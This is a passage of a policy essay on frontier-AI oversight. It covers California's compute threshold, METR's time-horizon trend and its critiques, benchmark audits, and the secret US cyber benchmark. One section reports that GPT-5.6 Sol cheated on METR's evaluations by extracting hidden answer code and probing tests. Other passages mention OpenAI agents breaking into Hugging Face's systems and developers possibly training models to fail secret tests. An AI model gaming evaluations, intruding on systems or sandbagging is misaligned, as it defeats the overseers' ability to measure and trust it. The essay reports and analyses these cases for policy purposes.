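The Department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and reserved the right to publish all responses with the senders' names. Publication would let critics check one another's figures. But the evidence that would help the Department most, such as unpublished training totals and test results, belongs to developers that keep it secret. A company could not use the form to submit private data showing that a model above 10^26 operations was unremarkable.

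Searches in late 2026 found neither the Department's report nor any of the comments. The state's register entry for the report, California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of 7 August. The Department may have released the comments somewhere less visible, and it still had until 1 January 2027 to deliver the report. The Department's privacy notice cites the state's Public Records Act, under which an outsider could request the comments.

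The form closed weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. That attack and others like it changed the state's politics. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend stronger AI safety rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Department can consider the incidents in its review, but people who responded by the deadline could not have written about them.

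### Heavier duties for the same companies

The resulting proposals came out in November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes plans for mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on using AI to design its own successors. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of these proposals is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, as Wiblin reports.

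Neither news account mentions a change to the definition of a frontier model. If legislators attach the new duties to the existing definitions, the threshold of 10^26 operations will help determine which companies must publish reports and which the state can order to shut down a model. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell defended imperfect thresholds because the duties were light, and that defence would no longer hold. A company just above the threshold would have much more reason to dispute it, and a dangerous model just below it would escape much stronger safeguards.

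The new bills also make the Department's advice more likely to become law. Its report is due less than four weeks after the session opens, so legislators could put a revised definition into the same bill as the new duties.

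## METR's time horizon, a capability trend challenged and corrected in public

A regulator that wants to track ability instead of compute needs a measure that works for both weak and strong models. Most tests don't, because models soon get nearly everything on them right. METR's solution is the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR publishes its code and results. Since March 2025 it has enlarged its set of tasks, corrected a statistical mistake and, though not obliged to, replied at length to critics.

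### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR built it in four steps.

1. It assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, and the longest take around 30 hours.
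2. It timed skilled people doing the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. For 21 tasks it had to rely on researchers' estimates.
3. It ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. It fitted a curve for each model that relates the success rate to task length.

The curve is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

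Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes and p was 80% at about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. With β set to 1, the curve puts the model's chance of success on a four-hour task at 1/(1 + 240/59), or about 20%.

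METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on that plot means horizons double at a constant rate. METR estimated the doubling time at 212 days in the first version of the paper, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, and at 207 days in a later version.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does an agent with a two-hour horizon have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

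### How officials use it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used METR's data in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) to estimate that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also draws on METR's trend. Its advisory panel includes representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, but the report endorses no particular regulation, according to an update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).

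No EU, US federal or Californian rule on frontier models uses a time horizon as a trigger. The closest is designation under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, where a time horizon could count as benchmark evidence, but no particular number of hours would decide whether a model is designated.

### Three doubling times for one trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

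| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The figure for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The later figures fell because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. So the trend since 2023 became about a quarter faster mainly because METR changed the test.

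METR found a mistake in its own statistics soon afterwards. Its curve-fitting software penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. METR removed the penalty on 3 March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the change cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The post includes both the faulty and corrected formulas but doesn't identify who noticed the problem.

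The choice of period matters much more than the mistake did. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, would require

log2(2,400 / 320) ≈ 2.9 doublings

That takes about 258 days at the rate since 2024, 380 days at the rate since 2023 and 571 days at the rate since 2019. Counted from the model's release in November 2025, those periods end in August 2026 at the fastest rate and June 2027 at the slowest. If the correction had taken the full 20% off the starting figure, it would have added only 29 days at the fastest rate and 63 at the slowest.

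A regulator that took a year to prepare safeguards would finish in time under the slowest forecast and months late under the fastest. The August date has passed, but METR's 2025–26 tasks can't show whether the fast forecast was right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

All three forecasts also assume that the doubling time stays constant. Some forecasters expect it to shrink, arguing that a system able to do everything people can would have no limit on its time horizon. In January, METR (2026) pointed out how much forecasts depend on this assumption. In one well-known model, changing how quickly doublings are assumed to get easier moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

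### The objections and METR's replies

A model that fails half the time is of little use for work that has to be right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%. METR replies that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend, since the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the original paper, every 212 and 213 days. That reply is useful for judging the speed of progress, but not for deciding what to delegate. METR agrees that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, but says it cannot measure a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

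The curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, which can mislead. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon for a model near the top of the range. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5, well within the published margin of error.

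That margin of error is wide because there are so few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks fell between one and four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were competing. The tasks' topics are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the margins for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially.

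METR largely accepts this. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in January that he had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He argues that the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score. METR also tested whether the public tasks, about 15% of the total, were inflating the results. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is just good at the kind of optimisation problem found in five of them, which would mean that those five tasks accounted for several hours of its horizon.

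The human times are weaker evidence than the name of the measure suggests. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged set and estimated the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the data listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. By METR's own analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR thinks correcting for such errors might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

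ErnestScribbler (2026), an outsider, has since rerun the analysis from METR's public data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28–47%. METR had left those people out because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The two adjustments move the horizons in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether METR's are too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. This hasn't been tested, and ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check.

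The meaning of the doubling time also depends on whether each doubling represents the same gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

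This affects the fastest forecast. Leading models passed through that easy range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so the rate since 2024 probably includes some of these easier doublings. But horizons kept growing beyond that range, doubling roughly every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this rate is much closer to the fast end of METR's range than to the slow end.

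### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference with a list of 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 of these signs, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half.

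METR also found that, on a few problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. It therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Horizons also differ by subject. Those for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

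Better evidence came in late 2026 from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often the developer's own agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work in October was probably two to three hours. Even METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released months earlier, was 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

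He is right about the level, and METR had warned against reading its horizons that way. The case about speed is less clear. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that modest success rate the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, but it can't confirm the 88.6-day rate, which would mean a fivefold increase over the same period. Outsiders also can't examine OpenAI's tasks or rerun its calculation, as they can with METR's.

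### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

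| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals about 235 days of progress even at METR's fastest rate.

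Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as instructed, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but the skill needed to break into a test's hidden files is itself relevant to a regulator worried about hacking. A law that applied extra duties above a 40-hour horizon would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring rule and covered it under either of the others, so the law would have to specify how to score cheating.

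METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers could examine the trend but not necessarily the scores. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

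### The results of November 2026

The shortage of hard tasks had been visible for some time. A few weeks after METR released the enlarged task set, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even that set as nearly saturated. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

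The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities have kept improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results partly answer critics who said that automatically scored tasks overstate the models' abilities. They also depend on human graders, whose judgements outsiders will find harder to recheck than a program's pass or fail.

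METR depends on developers when its work goes beyond public models. Two weeks earlier, it had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out, but outsiders could not check the assessment as ErnestScribbler had checked the time horizon.

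### Two benchmark audits

Errors in the tasks are harder to find than errors in the statistics. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. Kwa and colleagues used it to check their trend. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over the same period. They attributed the difference to poor estimates of how long the easiest problems take people.

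OpenAI, which had helped to select the 500 problems in 2024, released an audit of them on 23 February 2026. The Decoder reported the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because of the faulty tests, a model that wrote correct code every time could have scored only about 84%. A model that scored higher might have remembered the expected answers from training.

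Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which Epoch keeps secret so that models can't train on them. On 12 June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best model scored about 5% on that tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026. Most of that rise must be real, but a chart joining the two scores compares results on different sets of problems.

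| Benchmark | What outsiders can inspect | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Code, results and task lengths, but the text of only about 15% of tasks | METR corrected the tasks and the curve; a task's author spotted the odd lengths |
| SWE-bench Verified | The problems and their tests | OpenAI, which had helped to select them |
| FrontierMath | A few sample problems | Epoch AI published the corrections to its own benchmark |

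SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, which made them easy to audit but also easy to train on, and its flawed tests still went about 18 months without a comparable public audit. Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret protected them from being used in training, but it also meant outsiders couldn't check Epoch's count of errors. They would be able to check even less of a government benchmark that kept both its tasks and its scores secret.

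As a compromise, METR publishes the results for each task but keeps most of the tasks private. The Berkeley statisticians could use those results to test the curve, and ErnestScribbler could use them to test the human times, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether a private task is fair. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and updated another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. Outsiders could have suspected faults in the private ones from odd results, but only people with access to the text could have confirmed them.

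## The unpublished US capability test of 2026

The US government began building a capability test in 2026 but has published far less about it than METR has about its time horizon. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs security agencies to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems and offers developers a government review of the most capable models before release. The order does not use training compute.

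### The text of the order

The order followed the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which in April found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. According to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware), an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days for it. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the review shorter and voluntary.

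1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities". They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the NSA makes that determination, after consulting CISA and White House advisers.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
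4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

According to the text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. If only the partners had the model for the next two weeks, a full 30-day review would delay public release by 44 days. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as ending with public release.

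The order is less clear about who decides whether an individual model meets the threshold. Its literal wording has the Director determine only the threshold. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the Director also decides which models meet it, and objects that no outsider could then catch an error. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reads the order the same way, which is probably what the order's drafters intended.

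The executive order gives developers no appeal, as reports have said, and its closing section states that it creates no enforceable rights. That wording is standard in executive orders and doesn't cancel rights under other laws. The agencies could have added an appeal to the detailed framework, but no account of the framework mentions one.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government restricted two companies' models that same month, before the agencies had finished the framework.

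The first case concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On 16 June, the Brennan Center (2026) wrote that the federal government had banned foreigners from using Fable 5 the week before, and called the ban "chaotic". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government put both models under export controls and effectively took them off the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a requirement to suspend access to one model. These accounts may be compatible, since a company that can't determine every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone.

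Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed that Anthropic came under the controls two hours after it refused to withdraw a model that the government believed someone had compromised. Nobody has independently confirmed this. If he is right, the government acted because the model's protections had failed, and even a published threshold for cyber ability would not have warned Anthropic.

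The dispute ended in negotiation. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and then let them return. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. If it began in the week that the Brennan Center describes, it would have ended between about 27 June and 3 July.

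On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration, and that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The public release followed on 9 July, which fits De Mooy's description of a two-week restriction. Anthropic's models were probably still unavailable when OpenAI made its announcement, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

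Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats both episodes as uses of the order's voluntary system. But that system wasn't ready until August, and the government's power over exports comes from a separate law. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that could support a mandatory permit, and expects the courts to block one imposed without such a statute. The government could avoid that problem by using export controls, which a statute authorizes and which Congress exempted from notice and comment and from most of the usual lawsuits. Michael has said the government can use them against AI companies that don't cooperate.

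The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems close to the truth for the leading developers, though there is no sign that officials have pressed smaller ones to take part. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complaining to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

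### A finished framework that stays private

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House would not publish the framework. The White House declined to comment on that report, but its official had already said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

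The benchmarking process, the threshold and the framework are all secret, but news coverage tends to conflate them. The order applies the word "classified" only to the process, so it may have left officials free to publish the threshold, although Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The order doesn't classify the framework, and the official's remark suggests that nobody else has.

Even the invited companies have little to work from. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report, explains that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they rely on memory. According to an earlier report, also titled Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source paraphrased the government's message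 to companies as "you know what I mean".

This definition does not seem to fit the order. A model that a cyber benchmark shows to be dangerous need not be state of the art, and an equally dangerous model released a year later would not be. Excluding open models is even odder, because attackers could use an open model just as well and its developer could not withdraw it after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

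The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it. On 4 November, Michael promised that a federal task force would set out the laws that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Searches in early December found neither this guide to existing law nor the framework.

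Two groups of outsiders have tried to get the framework released. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for its standards, structure and operational details in a letter that nobody was required to answer. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

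The non-profit Protect Democracy went further by suing in early September to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In such a case the government must justify to a judge whatever it withholds. It can withhold properly classified material, but if the framework is unclassified it will need another ground, such as protecting companies' trade secrets.

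### Reasons for a secret test

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A realistic test of cyber attack might include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those tasks would help criminals exploit the flaws. Even tasks built on old flaws could show which methods the NSA considers most useful.

Publishing the tasks would also make the scores less reliable, because the tasks could end up in models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A model trained on the tasks would score too high, and because high scores bring extra scrutiny, the government would review a model it could have ignored. The greater danger is that a developer could train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks, which it could do far more precisely if it had them.

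These arguments don't justify hiding the framework. Publishing a rule about when the 30 days begin, for example, would not reveal attack methods. The Daily Signal also reports the defence that the document will change as the technology develops, but governments routinely publish rules and then amend them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the same outlet that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The coalition letter also accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions.

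NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST have published material on a closely related subject. On 16 October they released a definition of incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions and ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Publishing the trigger without the test

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the benchmark should be secret but argues that the government could still publish a trigger for review. She points out that for decades export rules listed the encryption key lengths and computer performance at which controls began, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes the same split for AI, with secret tests and a public trigger based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

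Encryption shows why the split used to work. US export rules have long controlled many products that use symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks a message, with keys longer than 56 bits. A 56-bit key has

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16

possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number that an attacker might have to try. The designer chooses the length, and a customer can find it in the specification. Neither needs to know how the NSA breaks codes. Other triggers are harder to separate from the way someone measures them.

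| Trigger | When the developer knows the value | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key length | When designing the product | Read the specification |
| Chip performance | When designing the chip | Multiply peak speed by bits per operation |
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Use the developer's figures or estimate them |
| Cyber capability | After testing the trained model | Repeat the test under the same conditions |

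A capability score means little without its test. If the government announced that it would review any model that solved 60% of its secret tasks, a developer would be no better able to predict whether its model would be reviewed. Scores also depend on the test conditions and the scoring rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) pointed out that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of model, compute and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on the scoring rules.

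De Mooy's split therefore doesn't transfer directly to capability, but workable substitutes exist. Officials could describe the ability in words, for example as finding and exploiting serious flaws in widely used software without human help. A developer whose model plainly did this would know to expect a review, though the developer of a borderline model would not.

Officials could also set a low bar on a public test and use the secret test to make the final decision on models that clear it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of 40 new models clear the bar and five of those 12 are found dangerous on the secret test. The developers of the other seven would each lose up to 30 days. Missing a dangerous model among the 28 below the bar would be a more serious error, and officials could estimate how common such models were by running the secret test on a sample of the 28. The public test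 would become less useful as models improved or were trained on it, so officials would have to replace it regularly.

A compute screen would be easier to apply, but De Mooy herself lists its well-known faults. Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply the rules to selected developers instead of selected models. A company would then always know whether the rules covered it, but a list of today's leading developers would miss a new company with a dangerous model.

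Much of what De Mooy wants does not require a numerical threshold. She would set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons, with only narrow security redactions, and could appeal to another government authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She says export controls already give companies such procedural rights. They are a better precedent for published triggers than for court challenges, because Congress has largely shielded export decisions from lawsuits.

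She also asks for published criteria for early access, which about 100 organisations had in August. The order contains no such criteria. Tom's Hardware reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute warned in The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria. It also proposes outside assessors for the secret test, drawn from federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

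### Proposals in Congress

Congress could require the disclosure that the White House has refused. The proposals so far deal with different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Transparency duties, independent audits and security tests, with a public threshold of 10^26 operations | Discussion draft in July |
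| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice to congressional leaders after the Commerce Department receives a report of a serious incident | Bill, not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) | Mandatory evaluation of certain models before deployment | Bill, not law |

The first would give developers a published criterion, but only by returning to compute as the measure. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from the week of the order, apparently the same text, that would also temporarily override certain state AI laws. The public might then lose some of the protection that states have already enacted.

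These proposals, as De Mooy and the Congressional Research Service describe them, do not include court review. De Mooy's own plan for an appeal to another authority would not guarantee a hearing before a judge either.

In late November, the lawyer Tam described several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law. Michael opposes new legislation, warning that 535 legislators could write a rule that might "kill the industry". The administration prefers its voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors will monitor the companies' models but have no stated role in checking the NSA's benchmark or threshold. Any bill that Congress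 doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

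## What outsiders need to see in order to check the numbers

Nobody outside the government can rerun the NSA's secret benchmark. Training compute should be easier to check because the arithmetic is simple, but developers control most of the inputs. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the legal definition.

### Estimating a training run from its hardware

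The 6 × N × D rule requires the numbers of parameters and training tokens. When a developer publishes neither, outsiders have to fall back on the hardware method:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

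The method works well when the developer publishes the chip time. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that amounts to between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes Meta's own total of 3.8 × 10^25. Both ends of the range are above the EU's threshold and below 10^26, so the uncertainty about utilisation has no legal effect.

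It would have one for a model closer to the threshold. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company trained a model on 10,000 A100 chips for "about three months". Each chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The estimates for this invented case follow.

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 6.5 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
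| 90 days | 7.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 |
| 100 days | 8.1 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | 1.35 × 10^25 |

Five of the nine estimates are below 10^25 and four are above it. A 90-day run would reach 10^25 at a utilisation of about 41%, and only the company knows whether its utilisation was higher or lower.

The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the newspaper got the number and type of chips right. A company with 10,000 chips might have used 8,000 of them for this model and the rest for experiments. The estimate also depends on the number format, since an H100's peak speed doubles when it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI mentions MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers didn't report the number format they used, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

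Assumptions about the length of training runs also go out of date. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier language model training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so an analyst who assumed the typical length from two years earlier would estimate about half the true training compute. The trend probably can't last much longer. Epoch estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

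Outsiders can estimate the size of a company's data centres from satellite images and building permits, but the largest sites are now so powerful that their size reveals little about whether a training run crossed a threshold. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic have in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in ten hours and 10^26 in a little over four days. Its size therefore shows that a training run above either threshold is possible there, but not that one took place.

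### How far off the public estimates could be

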